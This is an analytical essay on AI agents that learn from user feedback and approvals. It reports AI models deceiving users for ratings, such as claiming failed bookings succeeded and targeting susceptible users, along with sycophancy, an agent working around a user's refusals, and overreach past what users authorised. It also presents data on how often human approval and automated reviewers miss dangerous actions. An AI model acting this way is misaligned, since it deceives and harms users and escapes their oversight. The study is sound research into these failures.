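A correction provides more information than a rating. When Alice replaces the full train picture with a cropped one, the agent can compare its proposal with hers, and since they differ in only one place, it can identify what she objected to. But a correction doesn't show how far the agent should generalise. If she deletes the hospital picture, she may object to that picture, to all pictures taken in hospitals or to all pictures of Ben. The pictures she leaves alone are weak evidence of approval, because she may not have looked at them.

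When someone gives a reason for a correction, the agent can work out which other cases the correction covers. If the reason is "Ben doesn't want people to know he was ill", the correction also covers a beach picture in which he is still wearing a hospital wristband, but not a picture of Alice's sister, a nurse, at work on a ward. The agent could not have inferred this from the deletion alone.

However, people don't always know their reasons. When Railton asked students to explain their judgement of a trolley case, they would say it was just an intuition. Language models may also give stated reasons too much weight. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Kim and Khashabi found that detailed reasoning in a user's rebuttal made models more likely to accept the rebuttal, even when its conclusion was wrong. An agent should therefore check a reason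 against the person's other decisions before relying on it.

### Predicting permissions from past decisions

A system can also predict people's decisions without learning their reasons. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, from November 2025, tested this with 205 people in the United States, who imagined they were training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool, such as a social security number with a tax program. They could choose to always share, share this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share. Five of the questions included data the tool didn't need.

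One part of the predictor finds people whose decisions resemble the user's and recommends what they would choose. The higher-confidence recommendations then go to a language model, along with the user's own earlier decisions, age group and attitude to privacy. The model predicts whether the user will allow or refuse the request and gives a confidence level for its prediction.

The predictions were right 85.1 per cent of the time, but a program that allowed every request would have been right about 69 per cent of the time, because people had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test. When the predictor had none of a person's earlier decisions, it was right only 66.9 per cent of the time. Decisions from one to four earlier queries raised this to 77.7 per cent. Even with the full history, it predicted permission for 15.2 per cent of the requests that people had refused.

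The proposed remedy is to leave doubtful cases to the user. With a confidence threshold of 0.91, the predictor was right 94.4 per cent of the time, but it decided only 25.9 per cent of the cases, so the user would still have to answer nearly three-quarters of the requests.

Even the higher figure measures only how well a system predicts settled decisions, because only "always" and "never" counted as correct answers to predict. On average, people gave those answers to fewer than half of the requests. For the rest, they wanted the assistant to ask again next time. These cases matter most here, but the test doesn't measure whether a system recognises that a person wants to be consulted.

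Past decisions also include mistakes. People shared data about 78 per cent of the time when they wrongly believed that a tool needed it, and about 38 per cent of the time when they rightly believed that it didn't. A system that predicted these decisions perfectly would repeat the mistakes, so its accuracy isn't evidence that it protects people.

### Approval that rewards flattery

All these methods assume that people's evaluations are good evidence of what is good for them, or at least of what they would want on reflection. An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, tested this assumption on a large scale in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively, a tendency developers call sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the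 update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed on their own.

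The company's checks failed for a related reason. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy. It went by the users' reaction, which would naturally be favourable to a model that had learned to please them.

Ratings can also discourage an agent from asking questions it should ask. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in public use, reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying reply and rated the final answer instead. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. It also favoured flattery, because users tended to give ratings at the end of a conversation, when compliments and good wishes are common. Because of these biases and a failed experiment,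 the developers didn't train directly on the predictions and used them only as additional scores for ranking possible replies. If Alice's agent learned only from her ratings, it could learn to guess what "tidy" means instead of asking, because she rates the finished album and not the question that would have improved it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses idealised training, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and traces sycophancy to people's preferences. If people prefer agreement, a reward model that captures their preferences perfectly will reward it, so fitting the reward model more accurately would not solve the problem. The analysis supports replacing some human ratings with written rules or judgements by other models, and penalising agreement directly where a program can detect it.

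Written rules can reintroduce the same fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which automated judges could amplify sycophancy when their instructions described supportiveness as validation, deference or avoiding conflict. "Supportive" is a thick concept. A friend can support Alice by telling her that the hospital picture was a mistake, but a judge applying a rule that equates support with agreement would give this a lower score.

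Sycophancy is especially problematic when users disagree. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes an earlier test in which 11 models, in 48 per cent of cases, endorsed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. If Alice and Ben each ask such a model about the hospital picture, both may become more certain that they are right. An agent that then learns from their evaluations would be learning partly from the model's flattery.

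### Manipulation of susceptible users

Training on feedback can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small language model that already had safety training. Other models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to produce more replies like those rated very good and fewer like those rated very bad, then repeated the process using new conversations with the updated model.

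In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of travelling. In another, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings if the model encouraged them to give in. The model learned to do this within a few rounds.

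Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users susceptible. Even when only 2 per cent were, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged harmful behaviour only with them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, presumably because the tests contained none of the cues that set off the behaviour.

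Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent it, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but more often steered users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

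Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour. They argue that the result still matters as long as a small minority of real users give such ratings in some situations. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that a system can learn in training to identify and exploit such users. It doesn't show how many real users give such ratings, or how often systems learn to exploit them in commercial products that also use other reward signals.

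*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduced the targeting when the model could see users' traits, then examined training in which it could not. After this training, the model still distinguished users who were at fault from those who weren't, but it endorsed both more readily. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model took a user's side before training if it rated her case at least 7 out of 10, and that it now does so at 4. It still rates Alice's case for publishing the hospital picture at 5, but it now tells her that she did nothing wrong.

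### Users who disagree

A system that isn't told whose evaluation it is predicting can only learn an average. Suppose half of Alice's friends choose the funny page over the kind one 95 per cent of the time, and the other half choose it 5 per cent of the time. Overall, each page wins half the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives them equal scores. An agent using those scores would treat the choice as hardly important, even though it matters to nearly all of the friends.

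Separate predictions for each person avoid this, but they are harder to get right where people differ most. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, people largely agreed about sharing their hobbies and interests, and the predictor was right every time. They disagreed about payment details, and its accuracy fell to 59.1 per cent. It was right only 49 per cent of the time for one participant, who shared data freely about travel and health but refused to share it for shopping and finance.

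A system that knows an individual user can also target that user. Williams and colleagues warn that a model which adapts to one person's feedback could learn harmful behaviour that appears only with that person's profile. A designer therefore seems to have to choose between a system that treats everyone as the average user and one that can exploit each user's weaknesses.

The choice is easier if the designer trains the system to predict approval without rewarding it for getting approval. A permission predictor is scored on how well it matches Alice's decisions, so correctly predicting a refusal counts as much as correctly predicting a yes. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings is rewarded for getting approval, and hiding users' traits from it isn't enough, since training may then lower its standards for everyone. The designer can tell the system who Alice and Ben are, and use Ben's decisions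 rather than the group's average for pictures of him, without rewarding it for getting either of them to agree.

### When a system shapes the standards that judge it

A predictor can still change the people whose decisions it predicts. Suppose the agent publishes slightly more revealing pictures each month, and Alice's friends get used to them. After a year they call fewer pictures private. The agent's measured accuracy at predicting their judgements has risen, partly because their standards have moved towards its choices.

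Williams and colleagues produced a simple version of this. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it at first and so gave higher ratings later. The model learned to leave out the harmful consequences so that more users would try it. Williams and colleagues accept that the set-up was unrealistic, but it shows how a system can gain approval by changing the situation in which people give their ratings.

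A designer can't solve this by keeping people's standards fixed, because some changes are improvements. Railton asked his students whether a driverless car should swerve to save five pedestrians even if this would kill its passenger. Over several years, the share who agreed rose from 35 to 65 per cent. At first, students were much more willing to let the car kill a bystander than its passenger, but this difference disappeared over a term's discussion. He suggests that they had started to think about general rules instead of the character of an individual driver. They changed their minds while discussing reasons they could examine and reject.

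Ben's case is different if he stops minding only because the agent has gradually got him used to exposure. One test is whether people would still accept their new standard if they knew what caused it. Ben might decide that he used to be too shy, or he might be annoyed and want the pictures taken down, and the agent can't assume either answer.

### Later judgements and limits on learning

A system can get better evidence by asking people later, when they know how things turned out. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces OpenAI's first statement about the update, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A traveller who rates the booking assistant after arriving at the airport without a ticket won't reward it for claiming success. Alice may also judge the public page differently once she knows how Ben reacted.

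Delaying a rating doesn't help if the person never learns what went wrong. It could make matters worse if developers used the later ratings as a training reward, because the system could then be rewarded for lasting influence on the person. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve, though their own attempts with up to ten steps were too unstable to show much. Later ratings therefore seem safer as a check on a system than as its training reward.

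A designer can also ask for a more reflective judgement. Alice would see the page beside an alternative without the hospital picture, read what Ben thinks of it, and then say whether she still approves. The agent shouldn't decide alone what to show her, because it could select whatever makes its own choice look best. Asking for reflective judgements takes too long for every picture but is practical for an occasional sample.

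People who have never used the agent could judge the same sample. If regular users approve of more and more pictures that newcomers reject, the agent may be changing its users' standards. The gap could also arise because regular users have learned something or because newcomers don't know Ben, but it would still give the designer a reason to investigate, which the users' own ratings could not. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI similarly committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even if users' ratings look good.

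The most direct protection is to limit what feedback may change. Ratings could affect how the agent crops and orders pictures and how it phrases its questions, but a thumbs-up for one page should not let it publish the next without asking. Negative feedback could still make the agent ask more often.

If feedback can only make the agent ask more questions, it will eventually ask too many. The agent can correct this by proposing a change instead of inferring one. After Alice has approved forty deletions of near-identical sunset photos, the agent could ask whether she wants a standing rule that lets it delete such photos without asking. She would then be deciding on the rule itself, which she did not do when she approved the individual deletions.

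## Whether people's approvals can be relied on

Alice's approval of forty deletions supports a standing rule only if she looked at the pictures. If she was busy and pressed the button just to close the box, her approvals are weak evidence of what she wants deleted.

Overreliance means trusting a system, or a person's approval, more than its reliability warrants. Alice relies too much on the agent if she approves its proposals unread because the earlier ones were fine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as an agent asks someone to approve more actions, makes this bias worse. The designer relies too much on Alice if they treat her approval as a safeguard without finding out how often she notices mistakes.

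### Pilots who approved what they would have stopped

Airline pilots have far more training than Alice and far more at stake, but they too approve actions they should refuse. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while air traffic control sent them instructions, such as a new altitude. The automation proposed how to carry out these instructions, and the pilots could disallow its actions or intervene. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made them do so.

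*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, as when the crew is told to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unwanted way.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

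Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions are easy to miss. Pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments. They check particular ones to confirm that the automation is doing what they expect, which reveals a missing action but not an extra one. For example, some flight computers delete every altitude restriction on the descent when the pilot selects a different runway, because their designers assumed that the aircraft would land from another direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the crew to observe the restrictions, but pilots often don't notice the deletion.

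This is a serious weakness for permission, because overreach also means doing more than the user expects. If Alice approves moving the duplicates to the bin, she may check that they are there, but she has no reason to check whether the agent also changed who can see the rest of the album.

In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), pilots' high trust in air traffic control contributed to missed conflicts, perhaps because they assumed that the controller had already checked the instruction. Their low trust in the automation also contributed. Telling people to be suspicious of an agent may therefore not help, since people can be suspicious without knowing where to look.

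Automation can also leave people without the knowledge they need to judge its proposals. Olson describes a simulator study in which one system loaded air traffic controllers' instructions automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about their current altitude and were less likely to notice when an instruction told them to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, some reacted late or started looking for a fault in the autopilot.

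### Approvals in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) contains the largest set of figures on AI agents. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approved 97 per cent of its requests to take a single action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them.

The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users were careless. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic grants that most were probably routine. The figure for plans shows that users do object to some things, though many may have rejected a plan because they wanted the work done differently, not because they had spotted a danger.

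A better test uses a request with a known right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused. A language model that automatically reviews the agent's actions blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

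The testers blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions lengthened, falling from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, since the testers let through most of the dangerous commands even early on.

Anthropic also reports that the automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. A system that stopped every command blocked by either would therefore have stopped 943, six more than the check alone. Testers caught about 5 per cent of the 116 commands that the check missed.

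Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run for longer. The testers were also working in a test environment, where someone paid to finish a task has little reason to protect files that belong to nobody. People may be more careful with their own projects. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 13.6 per cent, but a designer would need evidence of a much higher figure before treating approval as a strong safeguard. In the earlier calculation about the duplicates, asking Alice was never the best option at 13.6 per cent.

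Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Such harm occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker evidence because Anthropic did not assign users at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

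Programmers' own accounts are only slightly more favourable. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 107 people answered questions about permission. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully and another 20.6 per cent said they approved by default, while 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring", he or she said. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards.

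### How each overreliance feeds the other

Suppose a designer adds an approval box and, reassured by it, gives the agent more powerful tools. The agent sends Alice more requests, nearly all of them harmless. She concludes that the agent is reliable and reads them less carefully. Her approval rate rises. The designer takes this as a sign that the agent is proposing what she wants, and gives it still more to do.

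The survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* supports Alice's part of this story. Of those surveyed, 31.8 per cent said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and 55.1 per cent were more willing to grant permission when safeguards limited risky actions. This greater willingness is sensible if the safeguards work independently of the user. But if the main safeguard is that the user approves each risky action, Alice is relying on a check that she performs herself.

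An invented example shows how far the results can differ from what a designer expects. Suppose an agent proposes ten harmful actions in a month and the designer assumes that users catch 90 per cent of them. The designer expects one to get through, but if users catch 13.6 per cent, about nine will. If the designer then adds tools that double the number of harmful proposals, the designer will expect two to get through, but about 17 will. If the extra requests also reduce the share that users catch to 5 per cent, 19 of the 20 will get through.

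A record of approvals doesn't show whether people read the requests, because a mistake that Alice approves looks the same as an action she wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. To find out whether people are reading, a designer needs a test like Anthropic's, which includes requests that people plainly ought to refuse.

### Yan's comparison of three designs

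Standing rules might avoid the problem, since people would write them before the requests begin. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions, or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

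The first group decided whether to allow each action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing some and sending the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and looking at private information. In each rule, participants specified whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first, or never take that kind of action.

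| Who decides | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the assistant asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, which refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than action-by-action approval. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

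The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision for later, and then often said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaches that the assistant carried out in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under a rule that allowed them. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped two overreaches without blocking anything the tasks required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask".

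It is harder to explain why people who had written rules also approved more when the assistant asked, and Yan's data don't identify the cause. Part of the reason may be that the strictest people had chosen "never" and so received no requests, but this can't explain why the group blocked less in total, because the total includes what the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel protected and take each request as a sign that the rules are working. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so those with the weakest protection did not sense that it was weak. Michael and Roesner likewise observe that frequent requests in commercial agents can give users the appearance of control while their actual control shrinks.

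Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which could have distorted the comparison. But among the earlier participants alone, the rules still blocked 25 points less overreach than action-by-action approval.

An approved overreach isn't always a mistake. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and says yes has permitted the purchase, even though she never asked for it. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. However, some approvals look less considered. Before the simulated day began, participants said which kinds of action an assistant should never take. The assistant later asked the rules group about such actions 56 times, and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may not have been paying attention.

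### Why the two studies differ

Anthropic's automated check did far better than people, whereas Yan's did slightly worse, mainly because the two checks handled problems differently. In Anthropic's study, a command counted as caught when the check blocked it, whatever the tester thought. The model in Yan's study flagged all seven overreaches but could only refer them to the participants, who approved 46.1 per cent of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the tasks required: booking the ride to the airport, binning a promotional email and deleting a duplicate itinerary.

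People also did much better in Yan's study, where they blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach when they had to decide on every action. Their only job was to supervise the assistant for a few minutes, and each action was described in everyday words. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had reason to expect some. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, were busy coding and saw one dangerous command among many requests. The two rates also measure different things, since people may welcome a lounge pass they didn't request, unlike a dangerous command.

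Alice's first afternoon with an agent would probably resemble Yan's study. After a month of harmless requests, it might be more like Anthropic's.

### Fewer requests about weightier actions

The simplest remedy is to stop asking about trivial things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in this mode the agent can read files and edit its project without review, because programmers can inspect and reverse the edits. This leaves people more attention for other requests. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

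Reducing the number of requests may not be enough, though. Yan's participants who received 10 requests approved slightly more overreach than those who received 18. The session was too short for much fatigue to develop, so fewer requests might still help over a month, but the result is no evidence that people become more critical merely because an agent asks less often.

The content of a request also affects whether people's approval can be relied on. Olson reports a simulator study in which nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error on it, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers. People tend to overlook actions that go beyond the task, so a request should begin with these, for example "This will also remove the pictures from Ben's copy of the album". *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends adding whether and how the user can undo the action.

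When an agent acts without asking, its permission has to come from the original request, so a designer can't drop a question just because people always say yes to it.

### Approval of plans

A plan lets Alice make one decision before the work starts, about things she understands, such as which pictures will go and where. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people engage with such questions, but Anthropic's figure doesn't measure how many dangers they caught. The pilots were worse at noticing faults in how the automation carried out an instruction than faults in the instruction itself. People who approve plans may miss the same kind of fault, because a plan mostly shows the goal. Alice could approve "Remove duplicates" without realising that the agent's test for a duplicate would include the blurred dinner picture she framed.

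Once a user approves a plan, nobody asks her about the individual steps. Her consent covers them only while the agent keeps to the plan, so the program must compare what the agent does with what she approved. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

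Refusals can fail in the same way. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on in a different way, and he could not tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. The study recommends letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If Alice refuses to let an agent upload her album to an outside company, she probably doesn't want it to email the pictures there either.

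### Standing rules that decide something

Rules preserve more consent than the other remedies when the system doesn't ask at the time, because the user has actually given permission in advance. Yan's result shows that many people won't commit to such rules when the categories are broad. They have some reason not to, since "never" rules in the study also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

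The software must also recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a separate program that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, based on their written descriptions. In a test, it let through 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

People often write rules to avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands without a request. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, and therefore do almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode suspends such broad rules. This protects people from permissions they probably hadn't thought through, but it also overrides a choice they made.

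Yan suggests that the system propose narrower rules. For example, after a user has approved several messages to the same person, it could offer to send later messages to that person automatically and keep asking about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, but she could do so as carelessly as she approved the messages. One careless click would then cover a hundred messages. Yan also suggests showing people examples of what a rule would do before they choose it. For Alice, the examples should include the hardest case the rule covers, such as the blurred picture beside its sharper copy.

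Users can write rules only if the product lets them. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval every time, with no way to give it in advance. Its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, did not let users set any permissions and opened Gmail without asking.

### Automated review with people as the fallback

Auto mode replaces most approval requests with a second model that reviews the agent's riskier actions. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It decides whether the user authorised the action. For instance, a request to clean up some branches (separate versions of a program) does not authorise deleting them in bulk. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row,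 or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

The reviewer makes mistakes about consent. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated an earlier remark or approval as permission. Making it stricter would block more harmless actions. A quick first pass missed only 6.6 per cent of the 52 actions but also stopped 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. A second, more careful pass reduced the needless blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent.

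Asking a person for approval helps only if she refuses the actions that the reviewer was right to doubt. In Yan's study, participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, and still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions. Each request described the action neutrally, so requests that explained why the action was flagged might work better. Designers could also make dangerous actions harder to approve. Auto mode's reviewer, for example, should never approve sending private code or passwords to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

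Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison (2026), a developer commenting on Anthropic's post in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated review is better than constant permission requests, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would have got through. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which protects the user even when every reviewer fails.

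When review is automated, no person consents to the individual action. The reviewer infers permission from the user's words, and this is closer to consent if the user chose automated review and knew its error rate.

Many users did not choose auto mode. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. People who had never set a preference were notified of the change but not asked to agree to it. They can switch back, but someone who closes the notice unread has not meaningfully consented to automated review. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps, though its safety figures come only from Claude Code.

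The reviewer's standard rules give Ben some protection, because they block certain changes to shared resources, which may belong to other people. But the reviewer checks only whether Alice authorised an action, not whether Ben did.

### Undo

The last remedy applies to reversible actions. Yan proposes that the agent act after a short countdown unless the user cancels, and that the user be able to undo the action afterwards.

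With a countdown, as with any veto period, the agent takes silence as permission, and undoing an action afterwards doesn't make it permitted. The agent has Alice's consent only if she agreed beforehand that it could act first and tell her later. She has good reason to agree to this for minor, reversible actions.

Someone also has to notice the mistake. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 52.3 per cent of those surveyed said they check an agent's work after it finishes, but people short of time may check only that the result works. If Alice empties the bin without looking, the designer has only moved the careless approval from before the action to after it. A list of everything the agent changed, with changes outside the task first, would give her a better chance of noticing them.

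Undoing an action helps least when information has reached someone who shouldn't have it. Three of the seven overreaches in Yan's study were publishing the user's travel plans, reading her bank transactions and reading her private messages.

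## Who answers for what a system has learned from its users

Suppose Ben added twelve of his own pictures to Alice's album and kept no copies. Her agent mistakes them for duplicates and permanently deletes them without asking, because it has learned from past approvals that people welcome such deletions. No programmer wrote a rule to delete Ben's pictures, and Alice never told the agent to delete them. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of blame.

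### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines, where the operating manual is the basis for dividing responsibility between maker and operator. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can decide what happens. A person using a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to the house, but the maker is responsible if it explodes, because the user had no reason to expect an explosion.

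No manual can do this for a machine that goes on learning after its sale. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. He also imagines a robot pet that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and runs into a small child. In outline, the argument is:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it and knows the relevant facts.
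2. The maker of a machine that learns in use cannot predict or control what it will do afterwards.
3. The person who operates it cannot do so either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the things the machine does.

In this argument, users are both operators and part of the environment the machine learns from. Matthias holds that as a maker's influence over a machine shrinks, the influence of this environment grows. Even if Alice's approvals shaped the agent, the first premise also counts against filling the gap by making her answer for it, unless she knew what she was teaching the agent and could control what it learned.

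### What a maker can foresee

The second premise is true of particular actions. A company cannot know that its agent will delete twelve of Ben's pictures on a Tuesday in March, but it can know that an agent that learns from approvals may stop asking permission, and that some people will lose pictures as a result. People often deserve blame for risks they could foresee only in general. A drunk driver doesn't know whom she will hit, and may have no control over the car at that moment, but she did control whether she drove.

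A maker can be negligent if statistical knowledge of this sort gave it enough reason to take precautions and it didn't take them. Matthias rejects such knowledge because knowing that nearly all lifts work well doesn't rule out errors, but negligence doesn't require that certainty. The evidence about feedback is now public, including experiments in which models learned to deceive simulated users for good ratings, and OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered people. The withdrawal also suggests that a company running a model on its own servers has more control than Matthias's lift manufacturer, because it can check for bad behaviour, limit what feedback can change, and withdraw an update.

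Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, accept that makers cannot predict some specific errors and could have prevented them only by keeping the machine out of society. They still hold people accountable for what such machines do, because machines, unlike children, are deliberately designed by humans. On this view, the decision that matters is whether to release the machine. They also point out that when a car learns on public roads, its customers have agreed to the risk but pedestrians have not. Ben, like those pedestrians, has not agreed to the risk he faces.

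Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, rejects the first premise as Matthias uses it. Porter argues that a person who took part in the decision to delegate a task need not have control and knowledge at the moment of the harm to be responsible for it. In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses lifting robots that adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. The manager and the developers appear to have been careful, but Porter still attributes the injury to them, meaning that it is a proper basis for judging them morally. Whether they are also to blame depends on whether they were negligent and whether the robot's purpose justified the risk to residents.

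Porter attributes such harms both to the people who design and approve a system and to the person who sets it to work. Alice therefore also answers for the loss, although she only asked the system to tidy an album and knew much less than the company. Attributing the loss to both doesn't mean that they deserve equal blame.

A small gap in responsibility remains. Even if a maker tests its agent well, limits what it can learn and uses it for a good purpose, a freak combination of events might still destroy somebody's pictures, and nobody would be to blame. But accidents that are nobody's fault are not new. Matthias himself mentions a NASA technician who loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible for that loss, and society pays for it collectively. The serious injustice would be to leave the victim with the whole loss, and the law can prevent that without finding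 anyone to blame.

### Liability without blame

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Under strict liability, a company must pay for certain harms even if it took all reasonable care, so nobody has to decide whether any engineer is morally to blame. A legislature might make the company liable because it can do the most to prevent the harm and can spread the cost over its customers. Suppose an agent has a million users, wrongly deletes valuable files for one in 10,000 of them each year, and causes an average loss of €300. The company would pay 100 claims a year, totalling €30,000, or 3 cents per user.

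But Ben may want more than money, such as an explanation, which an insurer's payment alone would not give him. Matthias says that a responsible person can explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or is someone toward whom attitudes such as resentment and gratitude are appropriate. The company could explain why its agent deleted the pictures and what it has changed since, even if nobody there deserves resentment.

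### The moral crumple zone

People often blame whoever was nearest for what a learning machine did, though Matthias worried that they would have nobody to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology instead.

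One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped to cool the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that clogged and started the accident.

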